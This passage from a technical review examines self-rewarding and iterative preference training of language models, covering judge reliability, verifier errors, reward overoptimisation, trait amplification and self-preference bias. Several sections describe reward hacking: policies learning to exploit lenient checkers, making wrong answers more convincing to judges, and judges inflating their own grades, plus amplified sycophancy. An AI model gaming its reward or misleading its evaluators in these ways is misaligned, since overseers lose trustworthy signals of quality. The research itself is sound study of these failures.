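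Judge training, which was meant to prevent scores from saturating, also went wrong, and the researchers had to drop it after round 2. The meta-judge preferred the judgment with the higher score 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time after one round of training. When two judgments gave the same score, its preference for whichever came first rose from 48% to 88%. The judge learned to give higher grades, and its average rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5. It also began to award 4.75 and 4.9, although the prompt asked for whole numbers, which separated some answers that would otherwise have tied.

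### Reading the probability of "yes"

Whole-number grades produce many ties. Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *IPO*, avoid them by asking a yes-or-no question, such as whether a piece of code is correct, and reading the probabilities of the two possible replies. The score is

$$\frac{p_{\text{yes}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}$$

In one example, a correct Fibonacci function scored 0.67 and a faulty one 0.35.

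On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known winners, eight small instruction-tuned models had average accuracies between 60% and 78% with this score, and between 17% and 50% with grades from 1 to 5. Guessing gives 50%, so the second range probably reflects more than poor judgment. Garg and colleagues observe that the grades often tie, and ties evidently counted as failures. Ties are less of a problem in a self-rewarding loop because it averages several grades and discards tied pairs.

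The yes-or-no score is sensitive to which question the model is asked. Garg and colleagues wrote separate questions for chat, code, mathematics and safety. When they deliberately mismatched questions and categories, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics fell from 56% to 21%. Two probabilities are unlikely to tie exactly, so the model was probably ranking most of the mathematics pairs backwards.

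They then trained Mistral 7B Instruct for one round of DPO on 4,000 prompts. Its average score on five tests rose from 50.8 to 54.4 with yes-or-no labels and to 53.1 with labels from an external reward model, but fell to 48.0 with 1-to-5 self-grades. (The paper gives the starting model's average as 53.5, but its five scores average 50.8.) Each test had only 500 questions and each model had one training run, so the first two methods are effectively tied. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, labels from the external reward model did better than yes-or-no labels, 14.9 to 13.2. None of these judges had trained on its own labels, so the result doesn't show what would happen in later rounds.

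### Successors in 2025 and 2026

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identifies another reason why plain self-rewarding can stall. Over four rounds on Llama 3.1 8B, the quality gap between winning and losing answers, as scored by GPT-4o mini, shrank to a ninth of its original size. DPO trains the model to make the winner more likely and the loser less likely, so when the two are nearly alike, these updates cancel out. The paper's method uses one of the initial model's answers as the loser whenever that answer scores lowest overall. It also trains a temporary next-generation model and uses that model's best answer as the winner if the current model grades it higher than its own best answer.

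*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has the model judge single steps of its mathematical solutions. The model writes six candidates for the next step and compares them in pairs. The best and worst become a training pair, and the solution continues from the best. In a test with GPT-4o as judge, its comparisons of steps matched human judgments 88% of the time, while its scores for whole solutions matched only 32% of the time.

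In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. The model checks its answer against each conversation's criteria, about eleven on average, and earns the points for each one it judges the answer to meet. Reinforcement learning updates the same model that does the grading, so the judge changes at every update.

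| Method and model | Training on self-labels | Outside test | Before | After | Comparison run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal, Llama 3.1 8B | 2 rounds | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled, judged by GPT-4o | 8.7 | 27.9 | 19.9 (plain self-rewarding, 4 rounds) |
| Process-based, Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 3 rounds | Six mathematics tests with known answers | 55.9 | 60.6 | 55.8 (plain self-rewarding, 3 rounds) |
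| Rubric-based, Qwen3 32B | 10 passes over 4,000 prompts | HealthBench Hard, judged by GPT-4.1 | 14.7 | 50.0 | 44.6 (frozen judge) |

The temporal method uses about as much compute in two rounds as plain self-rewarding does in four. Most of its advantage comes from the old losing answers, since using them alone reached 25.7 in four rounds. Those answers keep a wide contrast between winners and losers without adding information about what makes an answer good, and a policy could in principle satisfy such pairs by moving away from its old style. The method did raise accuracy on GSM8K, where style has little influence, from 53.0% to 56.3%, compared with 55.0% for plain self-rewarding.

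The average used to evaluate process-based self-rewarding gives two competition tests, with 30 and 40 problems, the same weight as tests with thousands. Eight more correct answers on those two tests account for about four-fifths of the 72B model's gain. The apparent decline of plain self-rewarding, from 57.1 to 55.8, depends mainly on three problems. The 7B model's results on the MATH benchmark are firmer evidence. Its score rose from 69.5% to 73.3%, while plain self-rewarding went from 69.0% to 70.2%. The judge's accuracy on held-out step comparisons barely changed, from 92.8% after its seed training to 92.2% after the last round. That seed training relied on outside supervision, because Zhang and colleagues chose the examples with a reward model trained on step-level labels and kept only those where OpenAI's o1 agreed.

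The rubric experiment comes closest to isolating circularity. Both runs began with the same Qwen model as judge, but one froze the judge and the other let it change with the policy. The run with the changing judge scored higher even in its weaker configuration, which reached 48.6. Agreement with physicians' gradings held up during training, probably because the physicians' criteria stayed fixed. The model could misjudge whether an answer met the criteria but couldn't change them. The judge was lenient from the start, giving the untrained model 28.8, while GPT-4.1 gave it 14.7. Ye and colleagues report that communication got worse as answers grew longer.

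Models can apparently write useful criteria too. In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026), a model improved at reasoning when its only reward came from rubrics it proposed itself. With random scores, it did not improve, and its performance dropped suddenly at around 200 steps. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a task-writer, a solver and a judge together. The judge was already very good, and its accuracy on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, rose from 92.6% to 93.9%. But a survey of reward hacking by Wang and colleagues cites experiments in which purely self-generated rewards often failed to produce a reliable judge without human preference data.

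Replacing the self-judge with an outside model gives mixed results. In the temporal experiments, a 6-billion-parameter external judge did about as well as the self-judge, and a 13-billion-parameter one did clearly better. In the meta-rewarding experiments, a 34-billion-parameter reward model did worse than the self-judge in the first round, perhaps because it favoured long answers. In DICE and CREAM, the prompted self-judge did worse than the implicit reward.

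### When is judging easier than answering?

The best argument for self-judging is that checking an answer can be easier than finding one. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures this as the generation–verification gap. The model generates many answers, scores them, and keeps those it rates highly. The gap is the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. If it is positive, training on the kept answers should help.

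A simple case shows what the gap depends on. Suppose that on one prompt the model is right with probability $p$, and that as a judge it accepts a share $a$ of its correct answers and a share $b$ of its wrong ones. Then

$$\text{gap}=\frac{p(1-p)(a-b)}{pa+(1-p)b}$$

If the judge accepts right answers at rate $a=0.9$ and wrong ones at rate $b=0.4$, filtering raises accuracy by 19 points for a model that is right half the time and by 5 points for one that is right 90% of the time. The gain is zero if the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often, or if the model always gives the same answer to a question, whether that answer is right or wrong.

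Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with 128 answers per prompt. On school mathematics, the smallest models had no gap, so they couldn't improve themselves. With suitable prompts, filtering removed a steadily larger share of the remaining errors as pretraining compute increased. On trivia, the gap was under one point at every model size. Only the largest models could usefully check a filled sudoku grid, although checking one is easy in principle. For Qwen2 72B, filtering raised accuracy on small sudoku puzzles from 9% to 26%.

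Training shrinks the gap. On GSM8K it fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and no more slowly in larger models than in smaller ones. When answers were scored by the probability of the word "Correct", which closely resembles Garg and colleagues' method, the gap disappeared after one round. Over the same rounds, the model became more likely to produce at least one right answer in a few samples but less likely to produce one in many samples. It had lost some rare correct answers, probably because the judge failed to recognise them. A judge can therefore keep its accuracy on a fixed test, as Zhang and colleagues' did, after it has stopped being useful on the policy's own answers.

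*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) also treats this gap as the driver of self-improvement, but measures both solving and verifying ability by the model's uncertainty. The measured gap can therefore close even when the model is confident in wrong answers.

For facts, the gap depends on how often they appeared in the model's training data. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise each fact before they could state it, and with enough training the two abilities usually converged. Further training on unrelated facts damaged recall more than recognition, which reopened the gap. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed the same pattern on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers.

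This fits with Song and colleagues finding no gap on trivia. The gap requires facts that a model can recognise but not recall, and many trivia questions may not involve such facts. The tests also differ, because Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers, whereas a model grading itself has to judge wrong answers that were plausible enough for it to generate. Davidson and colleagues also found that when a fact changed and models learned the new answer, they gave only that answer but still accepted the old one when judging.

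The gap between a model's ability to judge an answer and its ability to produce one can be factual, computational, as in Sudoku, or aesthetic, as when a reader can recognise good prose without being able to write it. Most self-rewarding experiments on chat depend at least partly on the aesthetic kind. Aesthetic quality has no answer key, so a rising win rate under GPT-4 can't show whether the model still judges better than it writes.

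The policy can also close the gap between answering and checking by making its wrong answers harder to catch. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) used Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge on GSM8K. In two of the runs that went wrong, a separate Qwen judge accepted 62% and 64% of the wrong answers, up from 35%. When that judge had to solve each problem before seeing the answer, it accepted at most 1%. This fix works on GSM8K because the judge can solve primary-school problems. It makes checking as hard as answering, so it can't be relied on for problems the judge can't solve.

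## Does a fixed external judge avoid the problem?

A fixed external judge removes the circularity, but it still makes mistakes, and training rewards the policy for any answer that exploits them. How well this works depends mainly on how good the judge is and how far training moves the policy.

### The loop with an outside judge

The best-known versions date from 2024. Tran and colleagues labelled each round's pairs with PairRM, a model that compares two answers at a time. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports that PairRM has only 0.4 billion parameters, yet the policy trained on its labels reached a length-controlled win rate of 26.4% on AlpacaEval 2.

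Dong and colleagues then published an open recipe. They trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters on a broad mix of public preference data and used it to judge a Llama 3 policy of the same size. They ran three rounds of iterative DPO with 20,000 prompts per round, pairing the best response to each prompt with the worst, as is usual. The policy's length-controlled win rate was 10.2% before preference training, 22.5% after ordinary offline DPO and 31.3% after iterative DPO. Maths and knowledge scores held up. Other settings raised the win rate to as much as 44.8% but significantly lowered the maths and knowledge scores, so Dong and colleagues used human evaluation to choose which model to present.

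Guo and colleagues' online AI feedback labels data during each training step. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the current policy writes two answers, a separate language model (the annotator) picks the better one, and a DPO-style update follows immediately. *Online Self-Preferring Language Models* (2024) notes that the annotator is stronger than the policy, unlike the judge in self-rewarding training. In a later variant, *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the annotator gives numerical scores, which agreed with people more often than its choices between two answers did.

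### Fixed errors and a moving policy

Because a fixed judge doesn't change during training, its labels can contradict the policy. Suppose the judge gives answer A an 88% chance of beating answer B, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2, but training overshoots and the policy's implicit reward gap becomes 3. If the reference model stays the same and the labels are soft, the next round of training pulls the gap back to 2. If the policy labelled the pair with its own implicit reward instead, it would record 95% and the overshoot would remain. Hard labels can't correct an overshoot, but a fixed judge using them would still label A the winner if training accidentally put B ahead.

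But a frozen judge doesn't limit how far the policy moves from its starting point. If each round uses the latest policy as the reference, the effective $\beta$ keeps shrinking, as it does in the ideal DICE loop. Dong and colleagues kept the original fine-tuned model as the reference in every round and trained on all the pairs collected so far. With soft labels, this design would have a fixed target policy, proportional to $\pi_0\,e^{r/\beta}$. But their best-against-worst pairs carry hard labels, so how far the policy moves still depends on the number of training steps.

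The policy can also exploit small errors in the reward model. Among answers to the same prompt, the scores of Dong and colleagues' reward model had an average correlation of only 0.06 with length, compared with 0.19 for an older reward model. The trained policy's answers still became significantly longer, and the researchers then tested a length penalty.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when a fixed judge produces reward hacking. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check accepts or rejects each answer.) Their checker accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let $p$ be the share of answers it accepts, and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The reward is $p$, while the share of correct answers is $p(1-q)$. If training raises $p$ from 50% to 80% and $q$ from 10% to 50%, the reward rises by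 30 points and correct answers fall from 45% to 40%. At any moment, correctness is falling if

$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt}>(1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}$$

They also derive what makes $q$ grow. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions in parameter space that most increase the log-probability of correct answers, accepted wrong answers and rejected answers. The log-odds of $q$ then change at the rate

$$p(1-p)\Big[(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)+q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2\Big]$$

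The first term is positive when the change that makes correct answers more likely than rejected ones also favours accepted wrong answers over correct ones. This could happen if both kinds of accepted answer share a confident style. The second term is never negative and is proportional to $q$, so accepted errors add more to their own growth as they become more common. The feedback comes entirely from the answers the policy samples, while the judge just accepts the same wrong answers each time.

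The training record may not show that the judge has accepted wrong answers. Moya and colleagues prove that prompts, answers, rewards and model probabilities have the same distribution whichever accepted answers are wrong. A developer therefore has to check some accepted answers against an outside standard.

### Overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as a policy trains against a fixed judge. Human labels are too expensive for this kind of experiment, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

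The gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. The gain in gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The first formula is for best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one that the proxy rates highest. The second is for reinforcement learning. The coefficients $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. In the reinforcement learning formula, the gain peaks at $d^*=e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at about $2.7d^*$. In the best-of-$n$ formula, the gain returns to zero at twice the peak distance.

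Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, while $a$ hardly changed in reinforcement learning, so with a better judge the policy can move further before its gold score peaks. If $a/b$ rises from 3 to 4, the distance to the peak grows 2.7-fold. Larger policies gained less from training than smaller ones, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also treated the gold model's scores as the truth, so the experiment doesn't measure any difference between those scores and what people want.

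DPO shows the same pattern without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters on a fixed set of human comparisons of summaries, using DPO and two related losses with seven values of $\beta$ each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the policy moved further from its reference, the win rate rose and then fell, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the curve well. With a weak KL constraint, most runs peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model declined almost immediately, and correcting for length did not remove the decline.

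These runs involved no self-labelling, so a rise followed by a fall can occur without circularity. Overoptimisation could explain at least part of DICE's bad third round. CREAM's external-judge run on Llama 3 also declined in its last round. Rafailov and colleagues found that, among models of the same size, the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs had no discernible relation to the policy's win rate, so a developer who monitors only that accuracy could miss a decline in win rate.

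### How good does the judge have to be?

Recent experiments vary the judge and hold the rest of the training fixed. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and science questions, each with its own list of grading criteria. A judge model decided which criteria an answer met. Before training, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the majority of a panel of three frontier models on 83% of the medical criteria, and the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92%.

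On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 with a score of 0.293, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, but other measurements support the result. At each checkpoint, they calculated how often the whole panel rejected the credit on criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn it. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong judge. A typical error was to give full credit when an answer supplied only one of the two things a criterion asked for.

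The strong judge didn't prevent a different failure. The panel members preferred the trained policy's medical answers to the original model's on 86% of prompts when they applied the criteria, but preferred the original model's on 78% when they judged overall quality without the criteria. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate and far less concise. About 90% of the weight in the criteria rewarded including something, and little penalised errors or padding. Training can thus make answers worse even when the judge applies the criteria correctly, if the criteria are incomplete.

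The same experiments also produced a warning signal that doesn't require an outside panel. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the criteria in its prompt, then measured how much less likely those answers became when the criteria were removed. This gap closely tracked the panel's scores in all four main runs, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and stopped shrinking at about the time the weak-judge policies stopped improving. The result is consistent with Moya and colleagues' theorem, which rules out a guarantee but not a signal that usually works.

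In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) use a task where a program can compute the true score exactly. A model with 4 billion parameters explains why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role, and the program works out which of them determined the decision. An explanation scores well if it cites those features and no others. The researchers then degraded the scoring program in seven ways and trained the model for 150 steps against each version. The model's true score was 0.73 before training.

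| Checker used in training | True score at the end (one or two runs) |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Works from an outdated rule list with one rule missing | 0.88, 0.84 |
| Uses a language model to identify the cited features | 0.87 |
| Confuses related features with one another | 0.84, 0.81 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.82 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Checks only whether the decision is right | 0.71 |
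| Ignores irrelevant citations | 0.69 |
| Asks only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.67, 0.64 |

The checkers in the last two rows are too lenient, because citing extra features never lowers the score. The model learned to cite nearly everything. In one late explanation, it cited eight features when only three determined the decision. On held-out cases, the checker in the last row gave the model a score of 0.94, but its true score was 0.67.

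Random misreading at 15% did about as much damage, but the noisy checker's scores averaged about 0.5 or lower, so a developer would have seen that something was wrong. Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that lenient checkers do 2.3 times as much harm as strict ones for the same amount of misranking, with a wide interval of 1.7 to 7.3. In ten further runs on different software, the checker in the last row did harm every time, clearly in seven, but less than half as much as before.

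The checkers with an outdated rule list or confused features did little harm because they still ranked explanations almost correctly. Best-against-worst DPO pairs use only the ranking, so a judge with systematically high or low scores should be equally harmless when training on them. By contrast, the checker that looked only at the decision gave nearly every answer full marks, which left the model with nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps.

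The researchers could predict these outcomes before training by testing each checker on explanations of known quality and recording how often it preferred the worse one and whether it scored too high or too low. This test suits a fixed judge well, but for a self-judge the result might not hold after the next round.

### What if the judge is retrained?

Between a frozen judge and a self-judge lies a separate reward model that developers retrain as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues' formula gives an optimistic estimate of the benefit. Suppose that the policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each. If every new model is as reliable around the current policy as the first was around the original, the final gain is

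$$k\cdot\frac dk\Big(a-b\log\frac dk\Big)=d\,(a-b\log d)+b\,d\log k$$

At the distance where the gain from a single frozen judge would peak, that gain is $b\,d$. Four stages would add $b\,d\log 4$, making the total about 2.4 times as large. This calculation assumes that distances add up across stages and that each new judge is equally good. The second assumption is more likely to fail.

Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report a successful case in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*. In each round, a separate model, DeepSeek-V3, marked the steps in the current policy's mathematical solutions. Tu and colleagues retrained their reward model on those marks and used it to choose the DPO pairs. Over three rounds, the average score of Qwen2.5 7B on four tests with known answers rose from 56.7 to 62.7, 64.0 and then 65.8. Retraining the reward model may have contributed only part of this gain,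 because when the reward models picked the best of 64 solutions, each retrained version beat its predecessor by just 0.3 to 0.5 points.

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) simulates reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and shows that even perfectly correct new labels may not be enough to keep a policy's quality high. The policy chooses a point in a ten-dimensional space, where true quality peaks at one location. The reward model, a small neural network, is retrained every round on recent points and their true scores. The policy moves towards the peak at first but then drifts away.

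The reward model's score is the true quality plus an error, and the policy can't separate the two, so it moves towards points that the model overrates. Retraining corrects the scores there, but by then the policy is already moving to another overrated region. In the simulation, a larger reward model largely solved the problem, and so did training on every point collected since the start. Keeping the latest 500 points instead of 50 didn't reliably help. A small model probably can't fit the new corrections without making its scores elsewhere less accurate, and keeping only recent points discards the old corrections.

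Gauthier and colleagues argue that ordinary training goes wrong because it ignores how the policy's answers will change the next reward model. Their remedy adds a correction to the reward:

$$-\big(r_\phi(x,y)-U(x,y)\big)\,\big\lVert\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big\rVert^2$$

Here $r_\phi$ is the reward model's score and $U$ is the true quality. The correction lowers the reward for overrated answers and raises it for underrated ones, most strongly where the score is sensitive to retraining. True quality is normally unknown, so a practical version uses the change in the score from the latest update. If retraining lowered an answer's score, the old score was probably too high.

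They tested both versions on a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy. A Qwen judge compared the resulting models' answers to 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Excluding ties, the version with access to the true scores beat ordinary training on 63% of the questions, and the practical version did so on 55%. This is modest support for the theory, partly because the "true quality" of an answer was only the probability a frozen Llama model assigned to it. The results also don't prove that ordinary training had collapsed.

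Fresh labels break the circle if they come from a source the policy can't influence and cover the kinds of answers the policy now produces. The reward model must also learn the corrections and retain them. Retraining restores the circle if the policy or the old reward model supplies the new labels. Even though the judge is a separate network, it then learns nothing from outside the loop after the first round. A milder circularity can remain even with outside labels. If developers pay for labels only on the answers the reward model rates highest, they will seldom discover the good answers it underrates.

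### Fixed judges and self-labelling compared

| | Fixed external judge | Self-labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Source of errors | The judge's training data, and answers unlike those it learned from | The policy's original preference data, plus mistakes from each later round |
| Errors over time | They stay the same, and the policy moves towards them | They can grow or change along with the policy |
| Correcting an accident of training | The next labels can reverse it | The implicit reward tends to preserve or repeat it, while a prompted self-judge may catch it |
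| Effect of a better policy | New answers may fall outside what the judge can assess | The judge changes too, but gains no outside information |
| Auditing | An error found once can be tested for in every later round | Each new judge needs another audit |
| Training reward as a warning | It can rise while quality falls | It can rise while quality falls |

A fixed judge therefore has the more manageable failures, but it doesn't necessarily produce the better policy. CREAM's external judge, which had the correct answers, easily beat self-labelling on Llama 2, but Ye and colleagues' frozen copy of the starting policy lost to a judge that kept changing. Freezing a judge keeps its errors from growing, but the judge also needs information that the policy lacks.

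## Does self-labelling amplify a model's biases?

In a self-labelling loop, a bias in the policy's answers could carry over into its labels and grow with each round. Roe and colleagues tested for this growth by deliberately giving models a trait, training each model on text from the one before it, and measuring the trait after every cycle.

### What happened to seeded traits

They used seven traits: sycophancy, misanthropy, hopelessness, superstitious optimism, a gushing mystical tone they call "bliss", pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and misalignment, which they seeded with risky financial advice. GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 questions per trait. They set the 15-point threshold for amplification above the noise in this scoring.

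| | Supervised fine-tuning | Document training | Continual DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The previous model's answers to requests for advice | Free-form documents by the previous model | Pairs in which the previous model's answer beats the initial model's |
| Starting point of each cycle | Initial model | Initial model | Previous model |
| Result | Traits mostly persisted or faded | 12 of 270 runs amplified the trait | Strong growth for superstition and bliss, moderate for misanthropy, minimal for misalignment |

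Supervised training did amplify traits in some runs, but small changes usually removed the effect. Superstition grew in runs with 24 seed examples, but with 26 it had almost vanished by the sixth cycle. Amplification appeared in 43 of 170 reruns with new random seeds. When Roe and colleagues also retrained the seeded model, it appeared in only 1 of 170, partly because many of the retrained models never properly acquired the trait. Larger datasets helped a trait persist, in some runs for 20 cycles, but didn't make it grow.

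Under continual DPO, however, superstition and bliss grew across a wide range of settings, and in some runs they became extreme. The growth mostly stopped when each cycle restarted from the initial model.

No model judged any answers in these DPO runs. A rule declared the latest model's answer the winner every time, to imitate users who always prefer the newest model. The experiment therefore isn't a direct test of self-labelling, but a short calculation shows that it comes close to one. Let $p$ be the model that supplies the winners and $q$ the model that supplies the losers. Given two answers $y$ and $y'$, one from each model, the chance that $y$ is the winner is

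$$\frac{p(y)\,q(y')}{p(y)\,q(y')+p(y')\,q(y)}=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}-\log\frac{p(y')}{q(y')}\right)$$

On average, then, the rule produces the same labels as a judge whose reward is $\log(p/q)$, which is the implicit reward without the factor $\beta$. An ideal round that trains from model $m$ would give

$$\pi_{\mathrm{new}}\;\propto\; m\left(\frac{p}{q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Labels from the implicit reward itself would give the same formula with an exponent of 1. Roe and colleagues also ran a variant in which the losing answers came from the model one cycle before the latest, and the trait again grew reliably. In this variant, $p/q$ is the ratio that DICE uses to score answers.

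The formula also helps explain why restarting works. With $\beta$ below 1, an ideal round would amplify the trait even from the initial model. The actual rounds fell far short of this ideal. Each was usually a single pass through 40 to 160 pairs, so it could change the model only slightly. These small changes add up when each round continues from the previous model, but restarting discards them. A trait grew in only one restarted setup, where Roe and colleagues used a large dataset and a learning rate that never decayed, and the growth stopped after the second cycle. Restarting probably helps by limiting the total amount of training, so it may protect less if each cycle is long.

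Continual training alone isn't enough to amplify a model's biases. Roe and colleagues trained one model continually on its own documents, without preference pairs, and found no significant amplification. Preference pairs matter because they push the policy away from the older model's answers as well as towards the newer model's.

An ordinary self-labelling loop would probably amplify such traits less than the seeded runs did. Its candidates all come from one policy, so a trait can affect a label only when one candidate shows it more than another. Its labels also reward quality, which in the ideal case grows as fast as the bias, while the seeded runs had no such quality signal.

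### The cost in coherence

Amplification usually damaged the text. After supervised training, the most superstitious model wrote little except emojis. Under continual DPO, the coherence scores mostly stayed high, but sentences became much shorter, and the bliss models wrote long strings of brief reassurances. Roe and colleagues call this damage a natural deterrent, since an incoherent model is easy to notice.

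Sycophancy was an exception. In the supervised runs that amplified it, the models remained superficially fluent but praised users for plans such as stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils. Those answers might well pass a coherence check. Roe and colleagues didn't test sycophancy under DPO, the method that amplified other traits most reliably.

### Do judges favour their own writing?

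Self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own answers too highly, is the bias people most often expect to grow in these loops. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) compared the verdicts of eight older models with human votes. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's answer.

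Such figures can mislead, because a model that answers a question badly is often also bad at judging other answers to it. In their reanalysis, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by taking cases where the judge's own answer was the worse one and replacing it with an equally wrong or inferior answer from another model. If the judge favoured the replacement as often as its own answer, authorship didn't explain the preference.

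Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this baseline. On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average of 33.5% of its vote, but it gave other models' wrong answers even more. But some of the bias was real. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers 62% of its vote, 19 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers.

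Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 judges on pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored within a quarter of a point of each other out of ten. Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43% for comparable answers by others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%. Self-preference is therefore far from universal, if the two scoring models were right about which answers were equally good.

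More recent judges look less impartial. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. Across the eight judges, this gap ranged from 0.32 positions for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Revealing the models' names made it slightly smaller.

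Every judge ranked the same answer, so its quality can't explain the gap. The gap may not be favouritism, though, because a model that favours thorough caveats will include them in its own answers and reward them in any answer it judges. The doctors' review might settle whether that preference is a good one, but it was still incomplete.

Tests with objective answers avoid this difficulty. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked judges whether computer programs passed particular tests, then ran the tests. When a program failed, most judges were more likely to pass it by mistake if they had written it, and GPT-5 was 20 times as likely. GPT-5's verdicts were 97% correct overall, so it probably made few such mistakes about other models' programs, which would inflate the ratio. Adjusting for difficulty lowered the ratio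 to between 7 and 15 in three of four difficulty bands, and in the easiest band GPT-5 made no such mistakes about its own programs.

Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on the setting. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that models share a strong preference for model-written text, but detected no extra preference for their own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had judges grade models' selections instead of their prose, which removed differences in writing style. After controlling for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge, it found no significant self-preference. However, labelling an item as the judge's own work was enough to change its score.

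### Why authorship alone can't bias the loop

Pombal and colleagues warn that self-preference could create a feedback loop in models that train on their own judgments. But in most self-labelling loops, the same model writes all the candidates for a prompt, so adding an equal bonus to its own writing doesn't change their ranking. If two drafts deserve 6 and 7, and the judge adds 2 points to anything it wrote, the scores become 8 and 9, and the same draft wins. In the Bradley–Terry model, the bonus cancels, as $\beta\log Z(x)$ does, because it is the same for both answers. It also cancels in reinforcement learning that compares each answer with its group's average.

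If a judge scores its own writing higher, this can affect the labels when the training loop includes answers from more than one model. The temporal version of self-rewarding, for example, draws some of its losing answers from the initial model. A judge that favoured its current style would reject those answers more often, whatever their quality.

Even when one model writes all the candidates, the bonus it gives its own answers may not be the same for each. A correct program already passes, so leniency can only help incorrect ones. If the model wrongly passes more of its own failures, it becomes worse at telling good candidates from bad ones, and its labels provide less signal for training. This leniency doesn't by itself favour any particular style.

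Pombal and colleagues also found that judges recognised only some of their own answers when asked which ones they had written. In the programming test, judges were 1.88 times as likely to pass failures they recognised as their own as failures from unrelated models. For their own failures that they didn't recognise, the ratio was 0.72. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) similarly reports that judges more often favour wrong answers they recognise as theirs. In a self-training loop, this could favour the candidates most typical of the model.

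### A taste for familiar text

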